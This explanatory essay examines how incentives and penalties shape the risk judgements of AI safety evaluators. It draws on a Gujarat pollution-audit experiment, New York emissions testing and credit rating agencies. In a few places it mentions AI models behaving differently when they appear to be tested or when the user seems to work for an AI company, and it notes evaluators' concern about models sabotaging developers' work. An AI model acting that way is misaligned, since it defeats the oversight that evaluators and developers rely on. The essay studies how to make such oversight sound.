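# Incentives and accountability of AI safety evaluators, and the confidence of their risk judgements

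## Who judges AI risk, and how penalties for error change what they report

AI safety evaluators are people or organisations that judge how capable, how safe and how well controlled an AI system is. They may work inside the company that built the system (the developer) or outside it. Most give the system questions, tasks or staged scenarios and analyse its responses. Some tests measure capability, such as whether the system could help someone break into a computer network. Others look for unwanted behaviour such as lying, and some evaluators also examine the developer's safeguards and procedures. Evaluators then make a risk judgement, which may be a probability, a grade such as "low", or a pass or fail. Developers use these judgements when deciding whether to release a model, and publish some of them in a system card, their report on the model's tests and risks.

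These judgements became much more important in 2026. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that outside evaluators work inside the leading AI companies. Executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia then signed a voluntary accord that includes working with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, and Krywko noted in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet exists for a rigorous audit.

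An evaluator can raise a false alarm by warning about a danger that does not exist, or miss a danger by giving reassurance about a system that is in fact dangerous. The evaluator rarely faces the same consequences for both errors. A false alarm may delay a product launch, and the people who lose money from the delay know whom to blame. A missed danger mostly hurts strangers, perhaps years later, when it may be unclear which of several evaluators should have caught it. An accountability asymmetry is a difference in who bears the consequences of the two errors, or in how heavily others punish them.

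### The kinds of evaluator and what each can lose

Company staff do the core work of judging AI risk. Under leading developers' safety frameworks, internal teams first assess what a model can do and then whether the safeguards suffice, according to the *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body. An employee who warns of a danger puts their salary, career and often company shares at some risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes pressure inside companies on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. Staff can also lose their jobs over whom they talk to, or at least come to fear that they can. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken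 its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right about the firings, such fear discourages warnings, even if the company never intended it to.

Non-profit evaluators include METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research, Transluce and SecureBio. They are small organisations, with roughly 21 to 50 staff at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research in January 2026, according to Brundage and colleagues. They have most to lose if developers cut off their access to models. Developers take part in evaluations voluntarily, so an evaluator who wants to see the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Brundage and colleagues think this may lead some evaluators to soften critical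 findings. METR has told readers that its work with non-public models and its free use of AI companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with those companies, although it otherwise takes no payment from them, as NPR reported.

Individuals at a non-profit can have a personal stake in what they report. Several evaluators have adopted a voluntary standard, AEF-1, with a checklist on working conditions and conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the checklist includes a question about staff who currently work for the developer but none about pending job offers. He cites a METR assessment of Anthropic in which one team member was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed this on its own website, so his complaint is more about a gap in the checklist than about concealment. Still, the case shows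 that an evaluator could lose a prospective job by reporting an unfavourable finding.

Government institutes have no client to please and usually have more money. The UK's AI Security Institute reports over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. But they too need developers to cooperate, as well as continued support from ministers, whose priorities can change. Nine countries and the European Union coordinate their work through a network that began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has since dropped "safety" from its name to become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) gives trust and confident adoption of AI as reasons for the work. The name change proves little by itself, but an institute asked to support adoption probably has more to fear from a false alarm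 than one asked to look for danger.

Commercial firms (consultancies, accountants, law firms, security testers) can lose a fee. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that a limited assessment of a few weeks to a few months would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and a deeper one $1 million or more. Other business with the client may be worth more than the fee. *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in Tom's Guide, notes that Anthropic will directly fund the work of its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and that the two already run a joint business group. In a well-known precedent from financial auditing, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so a blunt audit opinion put more than twice the audit fee at risk.

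Every evaluator has a reputation that a visible missed danger could destroy. Legal risk seems to fall mainly on people who test a system without the developer's permission, rather than on people who judge it wrongly. Researchers may have to break a developer's terms of use to probe a system's security. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* summarises a workshop where experts called for legal protection for outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues recommended a body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation for bad work, but no such body existed when they published.

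### Belief and report

An evaluator's report can fail to reflect how dangerous they believe a system is, even if every sentence in it is true, because of the words they chose or a doubt they left out.

Anthropic's account of its own progress in August 2026 is unusually well documented. The company wrote in its public report that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The factor mattered because Anthropic plans to have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development by the time AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one (Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). METR read a private version of the same report. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in that version, said this estimate was more likely too high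 than too low, and then admitted that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

So the public wording was compatible with Anthropic's private belief, but it would have left a reader more confident than Anthropic was. It also put the models on the less burdensome side of the company's threshold. This does not prove that the burden determined the wording, since people round and simplify for many reasons. METR, an outside evaluator, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

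Outside evaluators may also be unable to publish the evidence for their conclusions. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could state its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

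Incentives can also change what auditors believe. The mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors who get a badge and a desk and go to the Friday drinks come to see the staff almost as friends, and then find it difficult to criticise the company. Such an auditor might report exactly what they believe and still mislead. Rewarding candour would not help much in that case, because the auditor's beliefs change before they write anything.

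### The warning threshold

A small model makes the effect of penalties on the report precise. Suppose an evaluator must either warn or stay silent, cares only about their own losses, and believes with probability p that the system is dangerous. Three costs matter:

- a, the cost to the evaluator of a false alarm;
- m, the cost to the evaluator of a missed danger;
- f, the business the evaluator loses by giving any warning, right or wrong.

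If the evaluator warns, they lose f for certain, and they also lose a if the system turns out to be safe, which they expect with probability 1 − p. The expected loss is f + (1 − p)a. If they stay silent, they lose m when the system is dangerous, so the expected loss is pm. Warning is the better choice when f + (1 − p)a is smaller than pm. Collecting the terms in p gives the condition

p > (a + f) / (a + m).

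If a = 1 and m = 9, a missed danger is penalised nine times as heavily as a false alarm. With no business at stake (f = 0), the evaluator warns whenever p exceeds 10%. If any warning costs the evaluator 4 in lost business (f = 4), the threshold rises to 50%, and the evaluator stays silent about a system that they think has a 45% chance of being dangerous. At f = 9 the threshold is 100%, so even an evaluator who is certain of the danger does no better by warning than by staying silent.

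The threshold reaches 100% as soon as f equals m, whatever the value of a. An evaluator who loses as much by delivering bad news as by missing a disaster has no selfish reason to deliver it. Raising the penalty for missed dangers can in principle offset lost business, but the increase has to be large. With f = 4, m would have to rise from 9 to 49 to bring the threshold back to 10%.

All of this assumes that someone traces a missed danger to the evaluator who missed it. If investigators do so in only one case out of nine, the evaluator's expected penalty for a miss is 9 × 1/9 = 1, and the threshold is 1/2 even with no business at stake. Weak tracing therefore raises the threshold from 10% to 50%, the same increase that four units of lost business caused.

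| False alarm (a) | Missed danger, as the evaluator expects it (m) | Business lost by any warning (f) | Evaluator warns if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 50% |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 100% (never) |
| 1 | 1 (one in nine traced) | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 99 | 0 | 1% |

The last row shows the opposite case. Someone who faces ruin for missing a danger and almost no penalty for a false alarm will warn at 1%, and 99 in 100 warnings issued at that level of belief are false. If alarming findings bring an evaluator attention or donations, f could be negative. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces many non-profit evaluators to charitable money nominally aimed at existential risk, which might lower their threshold. But he worries that the same evaluators have close ties to the AI industry, which would raise it. It is not obvious which effect is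 stronger, and the answer may differ between organisations.

The threshold also affects how much confidence a reader should take from a reassurance. If an evaluator who warns at 10% stays silent, a reader can conclude that the evaluator puts the risk below 10%. An evaluator who warns only at 50% could stay silent, or grade the risk "low", while putting it at 45%. Readers cannot tell these cases apart unless they know roughly what the evaluator stood to lose.

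### Answering for the result or for the method

The penalties a and m are forms of outcome accountability, in which the evaluator answers for whether a judgement turned out right. The alternative is process accountability, in which the evaluator answers for how they reached the judgement, whatever the result.

AEF-1 works in this second way. SecureBio, which evaluates what models can do in biology, used the standard's disclosure form for its test of OpenAI's Astra model. It reported that it had agreed to five business days and received four, while AEF-1 treats at least 20 as often necessary. A reader can therefore discount the result without waiting to see whether anyone misuses the model, which helps when outcomes are slow to arrive. But people can follow a procedure and still judge badly. In financial auditing, according to Brundage and colleagues, inspectors have repeatedly complained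 of box-checking that risks missing systemic problems.

Outcome accountability works better when evaluators give a probability instead of a yes or no, because a probability conveys more about what they believe. It also lets others check an evaluator's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If an evaluator is well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance should occur. Measuring calibration takes many judgements, and even then a well-calibrated evaluator may not be useful. Someone who gave every model the same average risk could be perfectly calibrated, but their estimates would not help anyone tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

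A proper scoring rule rewards honesty directly: under such a rule, a forecaster expects the best score by stating what they believe. The best known is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it for weather forecasts in 1950. For a single event it is

(report − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better.

Suppose an evaluator believes that the chance of harm is 0.1. If they report 0.1, they expect to score (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 one time in ten and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 nine times in ten, an average of 0.081 + 0.009 = 0.09. If they report zero to please a client, they expect to score 1 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.10. Lower scores are better, so the honest report is the better choice. This is true for any belief p, because the expected score for a report r is p(1 − p) + (r − p)². The evaluator cannot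 change the first term, and the second is zero only when the report equals the belief.

Squaring the distance between report and outcome is essential. If the score were the plain distance, the honest evaluator would expect a penalty of 0.18 and the one who reported zero would expect 0.10, so the rule would reward people for rounding small risks down to zero.

But the honest evaluator's advantage here is only 0.01, and it shrinks with the square of the believed probability, so it is close to zero for very rare events. If reporting zero also keeps a client worth more than 0.01 on the same scale, the evaluator does better by reporting falsely. A proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only when the evaluator has no other stake in the answer. In the warning threshold, it addresses a and m but leaves f unchanged.

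### Why AI is a hard case

Serious harms from AI are rare, so penalties that depend on outcomes seldom apply. Suppose an evaluator reports a 1 in 1,000 risk of disaster for each of 100 models, when the true risk is 1 in 100 for each. If the risks are independent, there is a 37% chance that no disaster happens. The evaluator would then have a clean record and look no worse than one who had reported the true risk.

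Test results are an imperfect substitute for the missing outcomes. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is difficult to be sure results hold outside the test setting. Researchers at Transluce found that leading models behave somewhat differently depending on who the user appears to be. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from UK AISI, the British government's own evaluator, describes the science as too young for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe. An evaluator who misses a danger can therefore say, often truthfully, that nobody could have done better, and this lowers the penalty that any evaluator expects.

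A successful warning can look the same as a false alarm to an outsider, because no harm follows if the developer responds by adding safeguards or cancelling a release. In the worst case, critics treat every heeded warning as a false alarm. The evaluator then incurs a + f for any warning, and the condition becomes p > (a + f) / m. With a = 1, m = 9 and f = 0, the threshold rises only from 10% to 11%. But if weak tracing also means little blame for missed harm, so that m is 1, the threshold rises from 50% to 100%, and the evaluator has no self-interested reason to warn about anything.

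Finally, the harm from a catastrophe may exceed any penalty an evaluator could bear. A non-profit with 20 staff can lose only its funds and reputation, a consultancy can go bankrupt, and insurers limit what they cover. Suppose a missed danger harms society 999 times as much as a false alarm. Society would then want a warning whenever the probability of danger is above 0.1%. But if the most a self-interested evaluator can lose is 9 times their loss from a false alarm, they will warn only above 10%, even if every missed danger is traced back to them and they have no client to please. They will stay silent about risks between 0.1% and 10%, and a heavier fine can't change that because they have nothing more to lose.

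## Pollution auditors in Gujarat: an experiment on who picks and pays the auditor

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. The researchers changed the incentives of pollution auditors and then had other people repeat some of the auditors' measurements. The audits covered factory chimneys and waste water, but the experiment is unusually direct evidence on how auditors respond when a client can no longer choose or pay them.

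### The old system

Gujarat's High Court set up the audit scheme in 1996 because ordinary inspections were failing to enforce pollution limits. Industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to submit an audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. Auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent their report to the plant and the regulator.

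The scheme had strong formal safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificate. But hardly anyone checked the auditors' work, and the regulator thought the reports too unreliable to act on. Plants that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost around 40,000. These prices suggest that the regulator was right to distrust the reports, since many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

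Auditors risked losing a client if they reported a violation, and they risked very little if they hid it. In the warning threshold, this means a large f and a small m, so we would expect them to almost never report a violation.

The auditors' readings for suspended particulate matter, the dust and soot from a plant's boiler, fit that prediction. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit, and 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of it. Independent technicians who measured the same pollutant at the same plants found 19% of readings in that range and 59% above the limit.

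The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, but the technicians' did not. If plants had been saving money by cleaning their smoke just enough to comply, both sets of readings would have bunched there. The technicians also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported. Some auditors apparently wrote down a figure just below the limit even for clean plants, because that was cheaper than measuring.

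Across all pollutants, the technicians found 56% of readings within the limit, while the auditors reported about 84%. Duflo and colleagues treat the 29-percentage-point gap as the rate of false reports of compliance.

### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat during 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

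- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant could not shop around and the auditor gained nothing from a reputation for leniency.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plant. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically about ten days after the auditor. These repeat measurements are the backchecks.
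- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The researchers scored accuracy by taking the difference between the auditor's reading and the backcheck for each pollutant. To put all the pollutants on one scale, they divided each difference by the standard deviation of the backchecks, a measure of how widely those readings vary. They then averaged the results for water pollutants and air pollutants separately, and took the mean of the two averages. A score of zero meant that the auditor's readings matched the backchecks.

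Random assignment and pooled pay lowered f, the business an auditor could lose by reporting a violation. Backchecks and accuracy pay raised m, because a false reading now had a fair chance of being detected. In the first year nobody had announced a penalty for inaccuracy, though auditors may have expected the organisers to drop them if their readings looked biased.

### What happened to the reports and the pollution

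Near the end of the second year, the colleges also did backchecks at a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups. The standard errors in the table show how much each estimate could vary by chance. The true effect probably lies within about two standard errors of the estimate.

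| Outcome | Old system | Change under the new system | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reports of compliance | 28.8% of readings | −23.4 percentage points | 3.9 |
| Auditor's reading minus backcheck | −0.304 standard deviations | +0.210 | 0.073 |
| Pollution in the later survey | 0.076 standard deviations | −0.211 | 0.099 |
| Readings within the limit in the later survey | 57.3% | +2.7 percentage points | 2.7 |

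The firmest result is that false reports fell by about 80%. In percentage points, the plausible range for the fall is roughly 16 to 31. Around 30% of plants submitted no audit in a given year, which could have distorted the comparison, but the researchers still found a fall of 19 percentage points after correcting for the kinds of plant that were missing.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new system than at one under the old system (standard error 2.2). So the improvement did not come simply from more honest or more competent firms joining the new scheme. The within-firm comparison of reports with backchecks is less certain. The gap between the two was 0.153 standard deviations smaller under the new system (standard error 0.099).

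False reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of auditors' particulate readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of backcheck readings.

The evidence that pollution itself fell is weaker. The reduction could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.4 standard deviations, and part of the estimated reduction comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.114 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.058. They argue that the extreme readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations.

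The share of readings within the limit barely changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution. An accurate report put these plants at the greatest risk of punishment. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate audits seem to have reduced pollution only where the regulator was prepared to punish it.

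The gain would probably be smaller where auditors already do real tests, because auditors under the old system often took no measurements at all and so had a lot of room to improve. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect might fade over time, for example if the people doing backchecks began to collude with the auditors.

The experiment persuaded Gujarat's regulator to require random assignment of auditors from 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong. India's national Environment Audit Rules of 2025 also assign auditors at random, according to a summary by the legal information site TaxTMI. Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025* argues that Indian auditing will still need pooled fees and repeat audits by regulators.

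### Which part did the work?

The trial can't show which part of the new system made auditors more accurate, because every plant in that system got all the changes together and the sample was too small to test them separately. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI auditing, seems to refer to this trial when it reports that auditors were more accurate when a common pool paid them. The trial does not show that pooled pay would have had this effect without random assignment and backchecks.

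Accuracy pay started a year after the rest of the new system, which provides some evidence on what it did. During the first year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants under the new system gradually fell, presumably because the plants were getting cleaner. At the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, reported pollution jumped by 0.257 standard deviations (standard error 0.092) relative to plants under the old system. The researchers conclude that accuracy pay had an effect of its own.

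This is plausible, but nobody randomised the timing, and other things changed at around the same time. The researchers applied the scoring formula to first-year readings to show auditors how it worked, which also gave them feedback on their accuracy. The number of audit firms in the new system rose from 18 to 27. Either change could account for some of the jump. Auditors in the new system also reported higher pollution from the start, so accuracy pay can't explain the whole improvement.

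A smaller piece of evidence is that, in the last season, audit firms that had recently had a client backchecked became more accurate at plants under the old system, where the organisers had told them nothing about backchecks. The researchers tentatively suggest that these auditors realised someone might check those plants too.

Duflo and colleagues think that each part of the reform depended on the others to work. Without backchecks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still take a bribe. Backchecks would do little if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in work.

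### Car inspectors in New York

Vehicle emissions testing in New York State is a partial test of that reasoning, because the state fixed the price of a test but let car owners choose the garage. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) covers 28 million tests at 11,423 garages and other stations between 2007 and 2010. Owners whose car failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. For most stations, losing a customer meant losing repair work worth far more than the test fee, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere.

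Each additional rival within 0.2 miles was associated with a rise of 0.089 percentage points in the pass rate (standard error 0.026), after allowing for the car's model, age and mileage. Only 7% of cars failed, so for each extra rival, slightly more than one in every hundred cars that would otherwise fail would pass. The first rival seemed to matter about three times as much. The researchers estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have been fails over the four years if no station had had a rival that close.

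The number of rivals a station faces is not random, and Bennett and colleagues say their results are not definitively causal. But two further comparisons make an innocent explanation less likely. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, were not more lenient when other stations were nearby. And the effect was almost entirely limited to cars built before 2001, whose test was easier to cheat.

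Pierce and Snyder's *Discretion and manipulation by experts* examined an earlier change in vehicle emissions rules and found a sharp drop in the distribution of results at the legal limit, much like the bunching in Gujarat. When the state tightened its limits, over half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing immediately passed.

New York also audited its inspection stations nearly 7,000 times in 2010, revoking 66 licences and suspending 109. So a fixed fee and some enforcement did not remove the stations' incentive to please the customers who choose them, as one would expect from the Gujarat researchers' argument. The sizes of the two effects can't be compared directly, because the Gujarat figure is a rate of false reports and the New York figure is the extra leniency associated with each rival station.

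### What someone could backcheck in AI

A backcheck needs something that two people can measure separately. A chimney still smokes ten days later, and its output varies around a level that a second visitor can estimate. Some claims about AI systems can be checked in the same way.

| Claim | Possible backcheck | What the backcheck would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The model solved 40 of 100 test tasks | Run the same version again with the same tasks, tools and time limits | Whether the tasks reflect real dangers |
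| A safeguard was on, or the test computers had no internet access | Inspect the settings or the records of the test | Whether the safeguard works against a determined attacker |
| The developer had three security incidents last quarter | Count again from the original logs | Incidents that nobody noticed or logged |
| The model cannot carry out a certain attack | Let a second team try to make it do so | Whether a better team would succeed |
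| Criminals are unlikely to cause a disaster with the model | None until events unfold, and perhaps not then | Nearly everything |

Test scores are the closest match to pollution readings, but even they need many repetitions to be precise. If a model has an independent 40% chance of solving each task, two honestly reported runs of 100 tasks could easily differ by as much as 14 tasks. An evaluator could therefore misreport a score by several points without anyone being able to prove it. With 1,000 tasks, the difference between runs shrinks to about 4 percentage points.

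Testing for rare failures soon takes an impractical number of conversations. To support a claim at the usual 95% confidence that a model misbehaves in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations, a checker would need about 300,000 conversations without a single failure. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of conversation tested.

Recalculating a result from a developer's own records is a weaker check than taking a new measurement. METR's calculation of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures was a recalculation, so it could show that a summary was less informative than the data behind it, but not that the data were faulty.

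Backchecks can expose some dangers that an evaluator missed, but they rarely confirm a claim that a model cannot do something. A second team can disprove the claim by getting the model to do it, but if that team fails too, both may have missed the same trick.

The most important judgements often have no second measurement to check them against. An evaluator may conclude that a model will not sabotage its developer's work once it is in everyday use, or that future misuse is unlikely. Someone else can review the reasoning, but this adds an opinion rather than a measurement, and two evaluators who share an assumption can both be wrong. Repeating the test may not help either. Gujarat's plants knew their audit dates in advance and could run their filters harder on the day, so it mattered that backcheckers came unannounced. If a model behaves better whenever it appears to be under test, a surprise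 test would be as misleading as a scheduled one.

Random backchecks would also be less likely to reach an AI evaluator who writes few reports. If an auditor falsified readings at ten plants, and each had an independent 20% chance of a backcheck, the chance of at least one check would be 89%. At the same rate, an AI evaluator who writes two major reports a year would face a 36% chance. A single check is also weak evidence of whether an error came from bias or bad luck. And if pay for accuracy covered only checkable claims, evaluators would have a reason to spend their time on test scores and say as little as possible about future harm.

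### Random assignment without a second measurement

Random assignment doesn't require anyone to know the right answer, so it could apply to every kind of AI risk judgement. It would matter even for evaluators such as METR that take no fee for their assessments, because the developer still decides which evaluators get access. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) makes a similar proposal, in which several outside auditors whom the developer did not select would get access to a model before release.

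The practical obstacles are larger than in Gujarat, where dozens of certified firms could do much the same job. AI evaluators are less interchangeable, since a biology team can't replace one that tests computer security. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) considers private auditors appointed by a public body and expects fewer conflicts of interest, but possible delays and weaker access to evidence. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year for complex cases, though a longer assignment gives the auditor more time to grow close to the client.

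Brundage and colleagues recommend milder measures for AI auditors, including public registers of conflicts of interest, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and limits on selling other services to the same client. These seem worthwhile, but Gujarat's old scheme also had sensible rules, and its auditors still reported far too many plants as compliant. Gujarat's regulator could also shut down a plant that submitted no audit, whereas an AI developer that takes part voluntarily can turn away an auditor it did not choose.

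## Credit raters and earthquake experts: what follows when missed dangers are punished

Auditors in Gujarat reported dirty plants as clean partly because hardly anyone punished them for it. An obvious remedy is to punish reassurance more heavily when it turns out to be wrong. The United States tried a version of this with credit rating agencies in 2010. In 2012 an Italian court went much further and sentenced seven members of an official commission to prison for playing down the risk of an earthquake. Most of the evidence on how experts respond to such penalties comes from the rating agencies.

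### Why credit raters had little to fear

A credit rating is a letter grade for how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. On S&P's scale, AAA is the safest grade and D means default. Grades of BBB− and above are investment grade, and grades of BB+ and below are speculative. S&P, Moody's and Fitch take 91% of the industry's revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Credit Rating Agencies*.

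Since the 1970s, rating agencies have mostly charged the issuer (the company or government that borrows) rather than the investors who use the ratings, partly because investors could photocopy reports without paying. In the decade before the financial crisis, issuers' fees made up 90 to 95% of the agencies' revenue, according to Guo's *Credit Rating Agency Reform*. An issuer who expected a poor grade from one agency could try another, so an agency that graded harshly risked losing business, much like an auditor in Gujarat.

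Credit rating agencies risked little by giving ratings that were too generous. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang explain in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (2015) that agencies had persuaded courts to treat ratings as opinions protected by the First Amendment. Investors who sued therefore had to prove that the agency knew its rating was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was accurate, and most lawsuits failed before trial. Rule 436(g) also exempted agencies from the liability that other experts bear for errors in the documents issuers file when they sell securities.

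The agencies' worst failure involved bundles of debts, many of them mortgages. Within two years they had downgraded 90% of the collateralised debt obligations that received AAA ratings between 2005 and 2007, and 80% fell to speculative grade, as deHaan (2016), in *The Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings*, recounts. Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010, which increased the penalties in several ways:

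- Investors who sue now have to show only that the agency knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the security reasonably, or to verify the facts with independent sources.
- The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, can punish misstatements more easily. It can also suspend an agency's registration for a whole class of securities if its ratings are inaccurate.
- The Act abolished Rule 436(g).

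The last change backfired almost immediately. Agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings in the sale documents, the market for asset-backed securities froze, and the SEC suspended the change for those securities. The warning threshold is based on the assumption that an expert must either warn or reassure, but an expert facing heavy liability may prefer to give no opinion.

The new test for lawsuits is whether the agency investigated properly, but in practice investors sue after they lose money. An agency that investigated carelessly and gave too low a rating would probably never have to defend its methods. A process standard that people enforce only after a bad outcome therefore works much like a one-sided penalty for missed dangers.

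The Act still let issuers pay the agencies that rated their securities. Congress asked the SEC to study a system in which an independent body would assign agencies to some securities, similar to the way experimenters in Gujarat assigned auditors. The SEC finished the study in December 2012 but had not set up such a system by April 2014.

### Harsher grades, and a dispute about accuracy

Dimitrov and colleagues tested two predictions about the new penalties. Agencies might investigate more carefully and become more accurate, or they might protect themselves by giving lower grades than the evidence justified, since nobody was likely to punish them for pessimism.

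The researchers collected 26,625 ratings of bonds from non-financial American companies, announced between January 2006 and May 2012. About 30% came after the Act. They compared ratings before and after it, allowing for differences in companies' debts, size, profits and share price volatility. The odds of a speculative rating were 1.19 times as high after the Act as before. The standard error implies a plausible range from about 1.0 to 1.4, so this result is fairly weak by itself. It is also ambiguous, because lower grades could mean that the agencies had stopped inflating their clients' ratings.

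The study's main evidence of excessive caution is a rise in false warnings, which it defines as speculative ratings of bonds that did not default within a year. After adjusting for improvements in companies' finances, the study found that the odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high after the Act as before, which made a false warning about 14 percentage points more likely for an average bond. Without that adjustment, false warnings fell from 44.8% to 39.2% of ratings.

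That definition is rather hard on the agencies. If a rater correctly judged that each of 100 bonds had a 2% chance of default, and gave them all speculative grades, about 98 would count as false warnings. Dimitrov and colleagues acknowledge that defaults are rare, and they found the same pattern when they allowed two years for a default instead of one. But no investment-grade bond in their sample defaulted within a year, either before or after the Act. The study could therefore detect an increase in false warnings from extra caution, but not a reduction in missed defaults.

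Investors should react less to downgrades that contain less information, so market prices provide a separate test. Bond prices fell by an average of 1.02% around a downgrade before the Act and 0.65% after it. Share prices fell by an average of 2.46% before and 1.25% after, although this difference was significant only at the 10% level. Reactions to upgrades did not change significantly. Dimitrov and colleagues conclude that the Act made corporate ratings less informative without making them more accurate.

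deHaan reached nearly the opposite conclusion about accuracy. He compared corporate ratings from before the crisis (2004 to June 2007) with those during it and afterwards (July 2009 to 2013). Before the crisis, 27% of the bonds that defaulted had held an investment-grade rating a year earlier. During and after the crisis, none had. False warnings also fell after the crisis, and the agencies became better at ranking bonds by risk. He too found that grades became lower in most of his tests, so the two studies disagree mainly about whether the stricter grades were deserved.

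The choice of baseline probably explains part of the conflict. Dimitrov and colleagues' "before" period mixes a boom with a financial crisis, when downgrades moved prices more than usual. *The Rules of the Rating Game* (Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, 2018) separates the two. For companies outside finance, bond prices fell by 0.70% around a downgrade before the crisis and by 1.10% after the Act, so downgrades seem to have become more informative than in the boom. For financial firms, which are harder to assess, the drop shrank from 0.45% to 0.24%. Perhaps the penalty encouraged raters to do better work on the companies that were easier to assess.

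Investors may also have reacted less to downgrades because they no longer trusted the agencies, even if the downgrades were no worse than before. deHaan found that lenders relied less on corporate ratings after the crisis although the ratings had not got worse, and he attributes this to the agencies' disastrous mortgage ratings. Their reliance on Fitch, which had attracted less criticism, fell less. However, this explanation does not fit well with the stronger response that Jankowitsch and colleagues found for companies outside finance.

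Dimitrov and colleagues have a reasonable reply about the recession. The odds of a false warning rose about eightfold in industries where Fitch had the smallest market share, compared with a factor of 1.35 elsewhere. They argue that S&P and Moody's earn more from their reputation where they face less competition, so they have more reason to protect it there. Ratings also became stricter after the 2001 recession, but without this difference between industries.

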